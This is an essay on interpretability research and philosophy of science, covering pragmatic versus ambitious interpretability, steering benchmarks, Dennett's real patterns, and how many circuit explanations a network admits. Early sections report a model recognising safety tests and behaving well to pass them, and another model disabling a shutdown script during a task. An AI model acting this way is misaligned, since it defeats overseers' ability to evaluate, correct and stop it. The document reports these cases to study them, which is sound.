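In late 2025, Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues set out a research programme in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because progress was disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left a significant part of the activations unexplained, and this error showed no sign of going away. Experiments that delete a component were hard to interpret because other components can compensate. Models had also begun to use tools and act over many steps, so researchers had much more to explain.

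Under the new programme, each project has a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, called a "North Star", and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. Researchers try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

Google DeepMind's researchers take their main example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough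 for important work.

Sometimes researchers don't need to examine a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

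The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately these could reproduce activations using only a few dictionary entries. They now think this slowed them down, because nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would let them do. They learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and these mostly did not. But the dictionaries were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

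This programme is instrumentalist in its measure of success. Its proponents would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". But they also think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. They allow proxy tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Their position is closer to Stein's instrumentalism than to Frank's comparison of theories with knives.

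### Comparing steering methods

If descriptions are tools, researchers can compare them with other tools for the same job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for two jobs, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The team used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's small open models. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from other researchers' lists of labels for sparse autoencoder entries. A language model then wrote texts containing each concept, for training and testing the methods.

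In the steering test, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. An answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

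| Method | How it steers the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks for the concept in words | best |
| Finetuning | trains the model further on examples | second |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | learns one direction from labelled examples, for both detection and steering | competitive with finetuning and prompting |
| Difference in means | adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | behind ReFT-r1 |
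| Sparse autoencoder | uses the dictionary entry labelled with the concept | behind difference in means |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts one average activation from another. In the film review example, the favourable reviews have an average activation of (3.5, 2.5) and the hostile ones (2.5, 3.5), so the method gives the direction (1, −1). It was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and it outperformed sparse autoencoders there too.

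The labels may partly explain this poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled dictionary entries using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave each entry the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. They also kept only the entries that seemed able to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each one, which Wu and colleagues had not done. Sparse autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

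The comparison is inexact because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts and selected the most promising entries. But even entries chosen only for how well they matched the tags were surprisingly good at steering the model to produce text on the matching topic. Realists can take this as evidence that a label can be right or wrong about what a direction does, while instrumentalists need only the fact that the new labels are better guides.

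The success of prompting is awkward for instrumentalists. If the best description of a network were whatever steers it best, it would be a request such as "write about baseball", which doesn't describe the network at all. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting also has an advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions. An instrumentalist can use a benchmark to find the best tool for a job, but someone still has to decide which jobs a description of a network should do.

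### Belief and behaviour

One such job is deciding whether to trust a model, and some philosophers have tried to do this by finding out what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that people have less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans, but perfect access to what goes on inside them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that this access helps less than it seems to. (This is Daniel Friedman, not the Friedman who wrote about Carnap.)

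They call current internal methods too fragile for the purpose. For example, one truth probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A probe might also be tracking what experts widely believe, which is usually true.

Even a reliable probe might not distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and argue on that basis, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell whether the barrister believes her client is innocent, we would need to see what she says and does outside court.

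Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying how a model's behaviour changes as they vary its training, prompts, tools and previous conversation. They recommend "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether the models picked disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted significantly. Anyone deploying a model can use this result without deciding whether the model had beliefs.

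Friedman and Duede largely set aside the question of whether models have beliefs, which resembles van Fraassen's agnosticism about electrons. They don't reject research on mechanisms, but they think it needs to begin from behaviour, much as nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

Their criticism is strongest against probes tested in only a few contexts. A researcher could apply the same probe while varying the stakes, though Friedman and Duede think designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself. Behaviour can also mislead, as when Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Adding more tests would not have helped if it recognised those too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

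### What a metric can miss

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when people can't tell from a model's behaviour which hypothesis is true, for example about whether it is secretly scheming. He says it also helps people judge when a safety method will stop working, because if they don't know why the method works on today's models, they will have little warning before it fails on very different ones.

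Critics of the pragmatic programme add that learning how a model works and improving a metric are different aims. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than using methods that ignore them. If funders judge both kinds of project by the same metric, they may drop projects that teach us something about the model but don't beat the simple methods.

A method may also score well without detecting what matters. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's reasoning explicitly admits to lying. It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Some newer tools, which use a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raise a similar problem. The description might include a suspicion of being tested because the context makes one likely, even if nothing in the activations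 represents it. Such descriptions could be right on most of the benchmark but wrong in the cases that matter.

Pragmatists respond by repeatedly checking whether a proxy task still tracks the real goal, and changing the task if it doesn't. This sometimes requires them to care about mechanisms. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, subtracting the direction might have caused bad behaviour because the direction contained something related to misalignment, rather than because the model stopped recognising tests. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. The 8 per cent figure indicates how the model would behave outside tests only if the direction's effect roughly matches its label.

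Full understanding is hard to measure too. Gao suggests replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from a researcher's explanation, then checking whether the model still performs well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures so far. He is encouraged that his team can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen small components, but the team trained those models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

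### Would the two sides do different research?

Gao wants to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, an early, small language model, and then use what he learns from it to do the same for GPT-2. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with more realistic models, because tiny ones may have quirks that don't carry over. Its authors try to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. So people who want to find the true mechanism seem to choose different projects from people who want useful tools.

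The difference may shrink if instrumentalists count guidance for further research among a description's uses, as Stein's instrumentalist does. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, lists examples of such guidance in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image affected a classifier and used it to find a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", components that help language models continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a different type of model. An instrumentalist who expects more discoveries like these has good reason to support Gao's work.

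But useful discoveries are hard to predict. One commenter on the pragmatic programme objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that looking for practical results within ten years steers people away from breakthroughs. The researchers who proposed the programme agree that some people in the field should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want it to stop. A commenter who doubted that Gao's goal was attainable still thought the two of them might not "disagree much on what actions to take".

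Much of the remaining disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose a project to find a clean mechanism would take 12 months and, if it succeeded, would save other researchers 60 months. Someone who gives it a 30 per cent chance of success expects it to save 0.3 × 60 = 18 months and will support it, while someone who gives it 10 per cent expects it to save only 6 months and will not. Both judge the project by its usefulness. A realist might well be the more pessimistic of the two, since a network can have a real mechanism that is too complicated for anyone to find in a year. Gao himself says that full understanding might not be possible.

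The strong feature hypothesis affects research more than realism in general does. Someone who believes a network has a complete list of meaningful features has a reason to keep building larger dictionaries until they find them all. Smith would rather study what the features do and look for knowledge that no feature represents. Stein's instrumentalist could choose either project, depending on how promising the hypothesis seemed as a clue. As in Stanford's example of the funding panel, the choice depends on how confident someone is in a particular posit.

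## The middle view: patterns that are real because they compress

Van Fraassen's agnosticism about unobservable things hardly applies to a network's weights and activations, since anyone can read them. The remaining dispute is over which higher-level descriptions of these numbers, in terms of features or circuits, are true.

Both sides can appeal to the fact that anyone can read a network's numbers. A realist can say that all the evidence is available, since a false description of the network must conflict with some of those numbers. An instrumentalist can say that the numbers already contain the whole truth about the network, and that researchers talk about features only because they can't take in billions of numbers. But a list of numbers isn't an explanation by itself. Goedecke points out in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that a list of the billion neurons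 that fired wouldn't explain a person's decision either.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position between realism and instrumentalism, though about beliefs rather than networks. He took the reality of electrons for granted and asked whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is the point through which, for many calculations, its whole weight acts. It is not a physical part of the object, and philosophers disagreed about whether it is real or a useful fiction. Dennett compared it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to anyone. He thought centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces. He then used patterns to explain more exactly what makes some descriptions better than others.

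### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In every row, his program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gave five black squares. It then flipped dots at random, from 1 per cent of them in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest. He called the underlying pattern "bar code".

Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. You can always send the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits, or you can describe the bar code and then list the exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if there is a description of the frame shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

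The simplest way to list the exceptions is to number the dots and send the number of each one that doesn't fit. Ten bits are enough to name any of 1,024 dots, so nine exceptions cost 90 bits. A better code takes advantage of how rare the exceptions are. If the program flipped a fraction p of the dots at random, the best code needs on average about

900 · H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

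H(p) is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per dot needed to specify which dots are exceptions. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.081, so 900 dots take about 73 bits.

| Dots flipped | Exceptions | Bits, at 10 per exception | Bits, with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 50 per cent noise, knowing the bar code doesn't help you guess the colour of any dot, so encoding the exceptions alone takes as many bits as the whole frame, and the pattern is gone. At 10 per cent, a simple list of exceptions is no shorter than the frame, but the best code is less than half as long. Someone who knew only the simple list might wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

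Describing the bar code itself also takes some bits. If it takes 50, the full description at 25 per cent noise is 780 bits long, and above about 36 per cent noise the pattern no longer shortens the description. At 40 per cent, listing the exceptions would save only 26 bits, fewer than the 50 needed to describe the bar code. In a frame of 90,000 dots with the same noise, it would save about 2,600 bits, so whether a pattern shortens the description can depend on how much data there is.

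Dennett kept what he called a loose but unbreakable link between patterns and observers. The program that made the noisiest frame also had the bar code in it, but he was reluctant to say that the frame contains a pattern nobody could find there. Still, no particular observer has to notice a pattern for it to be real. Rewriting one of the noisier frames in a different number system would make the bar code nearly impossible to see. Creatures with other senses or interests might find patterns that we miss, and these would have been "there all along".

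### Two patterns in one frame

More than one pattern in the same frame can be real by Dennett's criterion. Suppose the bar code takes 50 bits to state and is wrong about 10 per cent of the dots, while a more intricate pattern takes 250 bits and is wrong about 4 per cent. Specifying the exceptions adds 422 bits to the first description and 218 to the second, for totals of 472 and 468. Both totals are about half the length of the dot-by-dot list, so both patterns are real, even though they disagree about the colour of at least 54 dots.

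More data may distinguish the two patterns. If both continue with the same error rates over 9,000 dots, the bar code description will take about 4,270 bits and the intricate one about 2,430. But if the intricate pattern only fitted accidents of the first 900 dots, it will fit the rest badly. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, therefore requires a description of a real pattern both to compress the data and to predict existing or future data much better than chance.

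Dennett called his view mild realism and placed it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Mild realism seems to be realist about whether a pattern is there and instrumentalist about which pattern to use. Observers don't choose how many bits the bar code saves, but they do choose whether to use it. Someone who wants to give a friend a rough idea of the frame will prefer the bar code, while someone who can tolerate only a few errors will prefer the intricate pattern.

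Two descriptions that differ on 54 dots can both be right if each includes an error rate, though a stricter realist may object that they can't. "Bar code with 10 per cent noise" and "the intricate pattern with 4 per cent noise" can both be true of the same frame. They conflict only if someone adds that the exceptions to the bar code are random, since the intricate pattern shows some order in them. Similarly, a researcher can give a rough but true description of a network, and would be wrong only to claim that everything it leaves out is noise.

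McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks this permissiveness has no natural limit. Any data set is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder, so it can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly distributed inside the earth, and about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local factors such as tides and currents. The first pattern is simple but leaves large errors, while the local ones are complicated and fit more closely. McAllister argues that no available criterion separates patterns like these from spurious ones, and concludes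 that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

Compression does rule out some patterns. Describing one of Dennett's frames as a fine chequerboard of single dots gets roughly half the dots wrong, so it saves no bits. Subtracting the equatorial bulge saves many. Recording a height to the nearest metre takes 15 bits if heights range over 20 kilometres, but only 8 if the remainder varies by no more than 256 metres. McAllister is still right that many patterns pass this test. The patterns in the sea don't compete, because they have different causes and add together. But two descriptions of a network may be rival accounts of the same calculation, and then it is harder to accept that both are real.

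### Grammar in language models

Linguists have recently debated whether grammar is a real pattern in language models. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that linguistic theory describes real patterns in the behaviour of both people and language models, even if neither has a circuit that corresponds to a rule of grammar.

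Futrell and Mahowald report a suggestion from the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman that they had Dennett's idea somewhat backwards. A standard example of real patterns is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Shapes emerge and move across the grid, and one can predict a great deal by following them instead of the cells. In the game, complex patterns arise from a simple basis, whereas in language Futrell and Mahowald see a tidy theory on top of a messy basis.

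Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to that belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. They conclude that a pattern can explain something, and be more than a convenient fiction, without matching any single mechanism.

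Raphaël Millière, another philosopher, was sympathetic but thought Futrell and Mahowald undersold what researchers could learn by looking inside the models. They share his enthusiasm for the research but expect less clean answers. They cite an experiment on sentences such as "What did you eat?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "eat". Intervening on part of a network showed that the network handles several related constructions in a partly shared way. The experiment did not find the algorithm that a linguistics textbook would describe, and they suspect that researchers may have to get used to "shades of gray". They add that anyone looking for a circuit that computes a rule exactly won't find one in a brain either.

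This is a good defence of grammar as a description of behaviour. It is weaker support for realism about what is inside a network. A realist about features needs patterns in the model's activations, and a pattern in the sentences the model produces need not appear there. Dennett, for example, located the pattern of belief in people's behaviour, not in structures in their brains.

Even a pattern in the activations may come more from the probe than from the network. Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and studies someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine that person's reactions to various strings of letters into a brain pattern that occurs whenever they see a German verb, but the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. Similarly, a very powerful probe might extract sophisticated concepts from a tiny model that can't use them. The length of the description should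 therefore include the length of the probe. If it takes a huge second network to find "German verb" in the activations, the label hasn't made the description any shorter. Goedecke, too, wants to see an intervention before trusting any pattern.

### Compression as a measure of explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn a similar idea into a way of scoring explanations of networks. They split the length of a description into two parts:

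total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

They call the first part complexity and use the second to measure faithfulness. The bar code corresponds to the first part and its exceptions to the second. Because a network's exact calculation is already known, Gauderis and colleagues limit how far the explanation may depart from the network and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, rather than the smallest total. Of the two patterns above, someone who accepts 10 per cent errors should choose the 50-bit bar code, while someone who accepts only 5 per cent needs the 250-bit pattern.

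A short explanation of a network's outputs could still be wrong about how the network produces them. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the network into components and require each component's explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct, within the limit, what the component does. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but not detailed enough. The researcher may also redraw the boundaries between components. In their example, a model identifies animals and their colours, and the two tasks look tangled together until the researcher divides the model differently and finds a simple explanation for each part.

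A user can measure the errors on ordinary inputs only or under interventions as well. Including interventions brings the measure close to causal abstraction and suits a realist better. An instrumentalist can use the same measure and treat the limit on errors as a description of the explanation's purpose.

Compression can also describe what a network learns about the world. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, treat training as a search for real patterns, since a trained model describes how inputs relate to outputs more briefly than a list of all the examples. They trained an image network to recognise the spread of breast cancer in lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. Given two new samples from that hospital, one cancerous and one healthy, the network scored the cancerous one higher about 98 per cent of the time. With samples from a second hospital,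 which prepared and stained its slides differently, the figure was 94 per cent.

Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the network learned some patterns connected with cancer, which both hospitals' slides share, and others found only in the first hospital's slides. Both kinds are real by Dennett's criterion, so a doctor can't tell from compression alone which kind the network is relying on. Pizzochero and Ratti say their argument doesn't depend on realism about the shared patterns. They also think it poses a problem for a no-miracles argument about such networks, for much the same reason that van Fraassen gives in his reply about natural selection.

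Some computer scientists go further and identify understanding with compression. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, object with the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand, but would have understood the planets no better. Kepler had a model of how the planets' motions are related, so he could predict observations instead of storing each one. On this view, compression follows from understanding but is not the same thing. Likewise, a researcher may find a compact code for a network's activations without understanding the network any better.

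Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people value such short explanations. They answer partly that people have limited time to show others that they understand something and to teach it. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it may have a good model of its subject that is too complicated for anyone to follow.

An experiment by Freeborn shows how a network can compress data well without using the variables a person would choose. He trained a network with about 700 parameters on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, generated by a short formula made of cosines and exponentials. The network learned a good approximation by joining many flat pieces. The network's description of the landscape is far shorter than the list of points but still much longer than the formula. Freeborn thinks much of what networks learn is "fractured" in this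 way, reliable in many places but not unified by a few principles. A researcher who used the formula to explain this network would misdescribe how the network works, even though the formula describes the landscape correctly.

### What the notion of representation is for

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what scientists gain by describing a piece of brain activity as a representation, whereas philosophers usually ask what property it must have to be one. He answers that the description lets scientists use a structure they already understand as a model of one they don't.

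If you found a strange computer on a beach, you would probably guess that some of its inputs stand for numbers, and then test whether it adds them. Archaeologists took a similar approach to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device. They worked out what its parts do by treating them as representing the sun, the moon and their motions. Neuroscientists also describe a mouse's brain as representing distances and directions, because the geometry of the mouse's surroundings is a good model of how its brain finds the way home. Richmond is tempted to reverse the popular slogan that the brain models the environment, and say that the environment models the brain.

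The Othello network fits this account well. The researchers knew how discs move on a board, and used the board as a model of how the activations change and affect the next move. On Richmond's view, they could do this without first settling what representation is.

He also finds the concept of error useful. When people sometimes see faces in electrical sockets, calling this a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the process that scientists mainly want to model, which they can then ignore or study. By contrast, Jacqueline Harding's conditions make the possibility of error part of what it is to be a representation.

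Richmond denies that this view is anti-realist, though it may sound like instrumentalism. He calls it "methodological nominalism" because he sets aside the property of representation without denying that it exists. Whether the borrowed model is accurate still depends on what causes what in the brain. His position has much in common with that of Stein's instrumentalist, who also expects a theory to get the details of nature right. Richmond's position leaves less for a realist to defend, because any system resembles many others. A mouse's hippocampus, the part of its brain that helps it navigate, would be a good model of another mouse's hippocampus, but nobody would say that one represents the other. An accurate model therefore shows that the causal structure is real, but not that the system represents whatever the model came from.

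*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, including Richmond, 2026) distinguishes three ways researchers use the word, and doesn't look for a single definition either.

| A state represents something if it… | Example | What researchers can study |
|---|---|---|
| carries information about it | the signals leaving the eye depend on which object is in view | how information changes from layer to layer |
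| carries it in a usable form, or in a form useful for the system's goals | a simple probe can read off the object | what later stages could easily pick up |
| affects what the system does | changing the state changes the response | how the system produces its behaviour |

Baker and colleagues don't regard the stricter uses of "representation" as more correct. The loosest use lets computer scientists compare the layers of a network without arguing about whether the layers "really" represent anything. But it can't account for some mistakes. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches the wrong way for a cup, even though the signals from their eyes carry as much information as before.

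Some disputes about networks disappear once people say which use of the word "representation" they have in mind. The Othello network, for example, carried information about whether a disc was black, though not in a form that a simple probe could decode. The dispute about realism remains for the third use, because whether a state affects behaviour in a certain way doesn't depend on what a researcher wants the word for.

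### Does it depend on who is describing?

The length of a description depends on the language. If our language had a one-letter word for the bar code, we could state the pattern in a few bits instead of 50. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the recipient's goals, prior beliefs and abilities. If so, it may seem that we can make any pattern real by choosing the right language.

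Dennett ruled out the easiest version of this trick, which is to call the six frames A to F and transmit each one as a single letter. The system has to work for every possible frame of 900 dots, and there are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so telling them all apart takes names of up to 900 bits. Giving one frame a special short name makes the descriptions of other frames longer.

There is also a mathematical reply. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) describe a universal way of assigning probabilities to strings of data that predicts as well as any rival of the same general kind, up to a constant factor. That factor corresponds to a fixed number of bits in description length. For example, a program in one programming language will also run in another if you put a translator in front of it. If the translator in each direction takes 5,000 bits, the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages never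 differ by more than 5,000 bits, however much data there is.

For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, a difference of 5,000 bits is negligible. A description that saves a billion bits in one of these languages also saves about a billion in the other. But for a frame of 900 dots, the difference is larger than the whole frame. The explanations researchers compare are often short too. "It adds x and y first" and "it adds y and z first" differ by a few letters, and the mathematical result gives no reason to prefer either.

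The describer's interests also matter before any measuring starts, because someone has to choose which data to describe and which errors matter. A description of a chatbot's activations on everyday questions may be very short but leave out the rare inputs that make the chatbot dangerous. Once people have fixed the data, the description language and the errors they will accept, whether a description compresses the data no longer depends on them. Two researchers who make different choices can each be right about a different pattern, but if they make the same choices and still disagree about how much a description compresses the data, at least one of them is wrong.

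## Does the evidence single out one description of a network?

Two different patterns in one of Dennett's frames can both be real, because each description has its own error rate. But researchers who explain networks often write about *the* circuit for a task, which suggests that their experiments rule out every other explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumptions fix its value uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to explanations of networks, which are identifiable if no other explanation meets the chosen standards of validity. They tested this on very small networks and usually found many explanations that met the standards equally well. How much this matters depends on whether the explanations actually conflict.

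### Rewordings and rivals

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the network outputs their sum, 4. We can redescribe the layer with two other numbers,

u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂,

so that u = 4, v = 2 and the output is simply u. This sounds like a different mechanism. On the first description the network still has to add two numbers, and on the second it already holds the answer, along with a number it ignores. But we can always translate back, since x₁ = (u + v)/2 and x₂ = (u − v)/2. Raising x₁ from 3 to 5 raises u to 6 and v to 4, and both descriptions predict an output of 6. Setting v to 0 and leaving u alone makes x₁ and x₂ both 2, and both descriptions predict an output of 4. Each description predicts the result of every intervention stated in the other, so they are rewordings of a single claim. A realist can accept both, just as one can give a distance in miles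 or in kilometres.

Rival descriptions of a network make conflicting predictions. Exclusive-or takes two yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if exactly one of them is "yes". One way to compute it, which I'll call the either-but-not-both method, is to check whether at least one input is "yes" and whether both are, and to output "yes" if at least one is but not both. The one-alone method checks whether only the first input is "yes" and whether only the second is, and outputs "yes" if either is the case.

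| Inputs | At least one? | Both? | Only the first? | Only the second? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no, yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes, no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| yes, yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a particular unit holds "both?" or "only the first?". They can test this by running the network on "no, no" and copying in the unit's value from a run on "yes, no". If the unit holds "both?", the copied value is "no" and the output stays "no". If it holds "only the first?", the copied value is "yes" and the output changes to "yes". The two descriptions are rivals because they predict different results for the same experiment on the same unit. However, a network with spare units could compute all four intermediate answers in different places, and so contain both methods.

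It isn't always obvious whether two descriptions are rivals or rewordings of each other. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, they say, posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Physicists can translate between the two for most ordinary systems, so someone could equally well call them rewordings.

### Counting explanations in small networks

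Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They tested two strategies researchers use to find explanations. One is to look for a circuit that can do the task and then work out what its units compute ("where-then-what"). The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for a place in the network where interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts ("what-then-where").

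Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which they trained to compute exclusive-or. For the first strategy, they tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed every logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with each unit's activations. This produced 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. For the second strategy, they proposed only two algorithms and searched for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network, including some for each algorithm.

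They also list interpretations of a circuit from another network trained on the same task, which show where some of the variety comes from. One unit's activation is highest when neither input is "yes", lower when one is, and lowest when both are. To interpret the unit as a yes-or-no variable, a researcher has to choose a threshold between high and low activations. The unit computes "not both" if the threshold is about 0, and "neither" if it is about 0.32. These interpretations conflict only because each allows the unit just two values. Saying that the unit's activation falls as the number of "yes" inputs rises covers both interpretations and describes the unit more accurately.

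Some other pairs on the list differ even less. In one pair, the first interpretation is that a later unit computes whether at least one of "not both" and "neither" is true, and the second is that it only copies "not both". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so the two interpretations give the same result for every input. An experimenter might still distinguish them by forcing the earlier units into a combination that no input produces. The large totals therefore include some interpretations that further experiments could rule out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed an intervention test.

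When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the counts for the first strategy are underestimates because the team skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match under the second.

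Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models may therefore have fewer explanations too, since they do many things with the same components. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

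Méloux et al. (2025) doubt that a preference for simple explanations would single out one description of a network, and ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. Stricter standards might help, such as requiring researchers to show that the parts left out of a circuit make no difference. Alternatively, researchers could give up on uniqueness and ask only that explanations help people predict and control the network.

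In a similar earlier dispute, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their method still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues regard the matter as settled once each side states its aims. An instrumentalist can accept that, but a realist will still want to know whether the pathway is dormant in ordinary use.

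### Different circuits, same computation

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a circuit several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target.

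The team drew the words from four bands, according to how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a mixed condition. To find a circuit, an algorithm tests each connection between the model's components. It replaces what the connection carries with the value from a prompt in which random words replace the repeated ones, and removes the connection if this hardly changes the model's output. The team ran three searches per condition for each of five models, which gave 75 circuits across the five conditions.

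In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of the connections that appeared in either one. Two searches within the same band shared only 39 per cent, so most of the difference had nothing to do with the words. Circuits for rare words were also larger than circuits for common words in the four larger models. A researcher who had looked only at structure might have taken the differences between bands as evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

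The team then tested whether the connections found for only one band helped that band more than the others. In the largest model, adding them to the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on words from their own band and by 73.3 points on words from the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the connections' own band. Swapping the internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands also worked as well as swapping it within a band, although neither swap worked well in the smallest model. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

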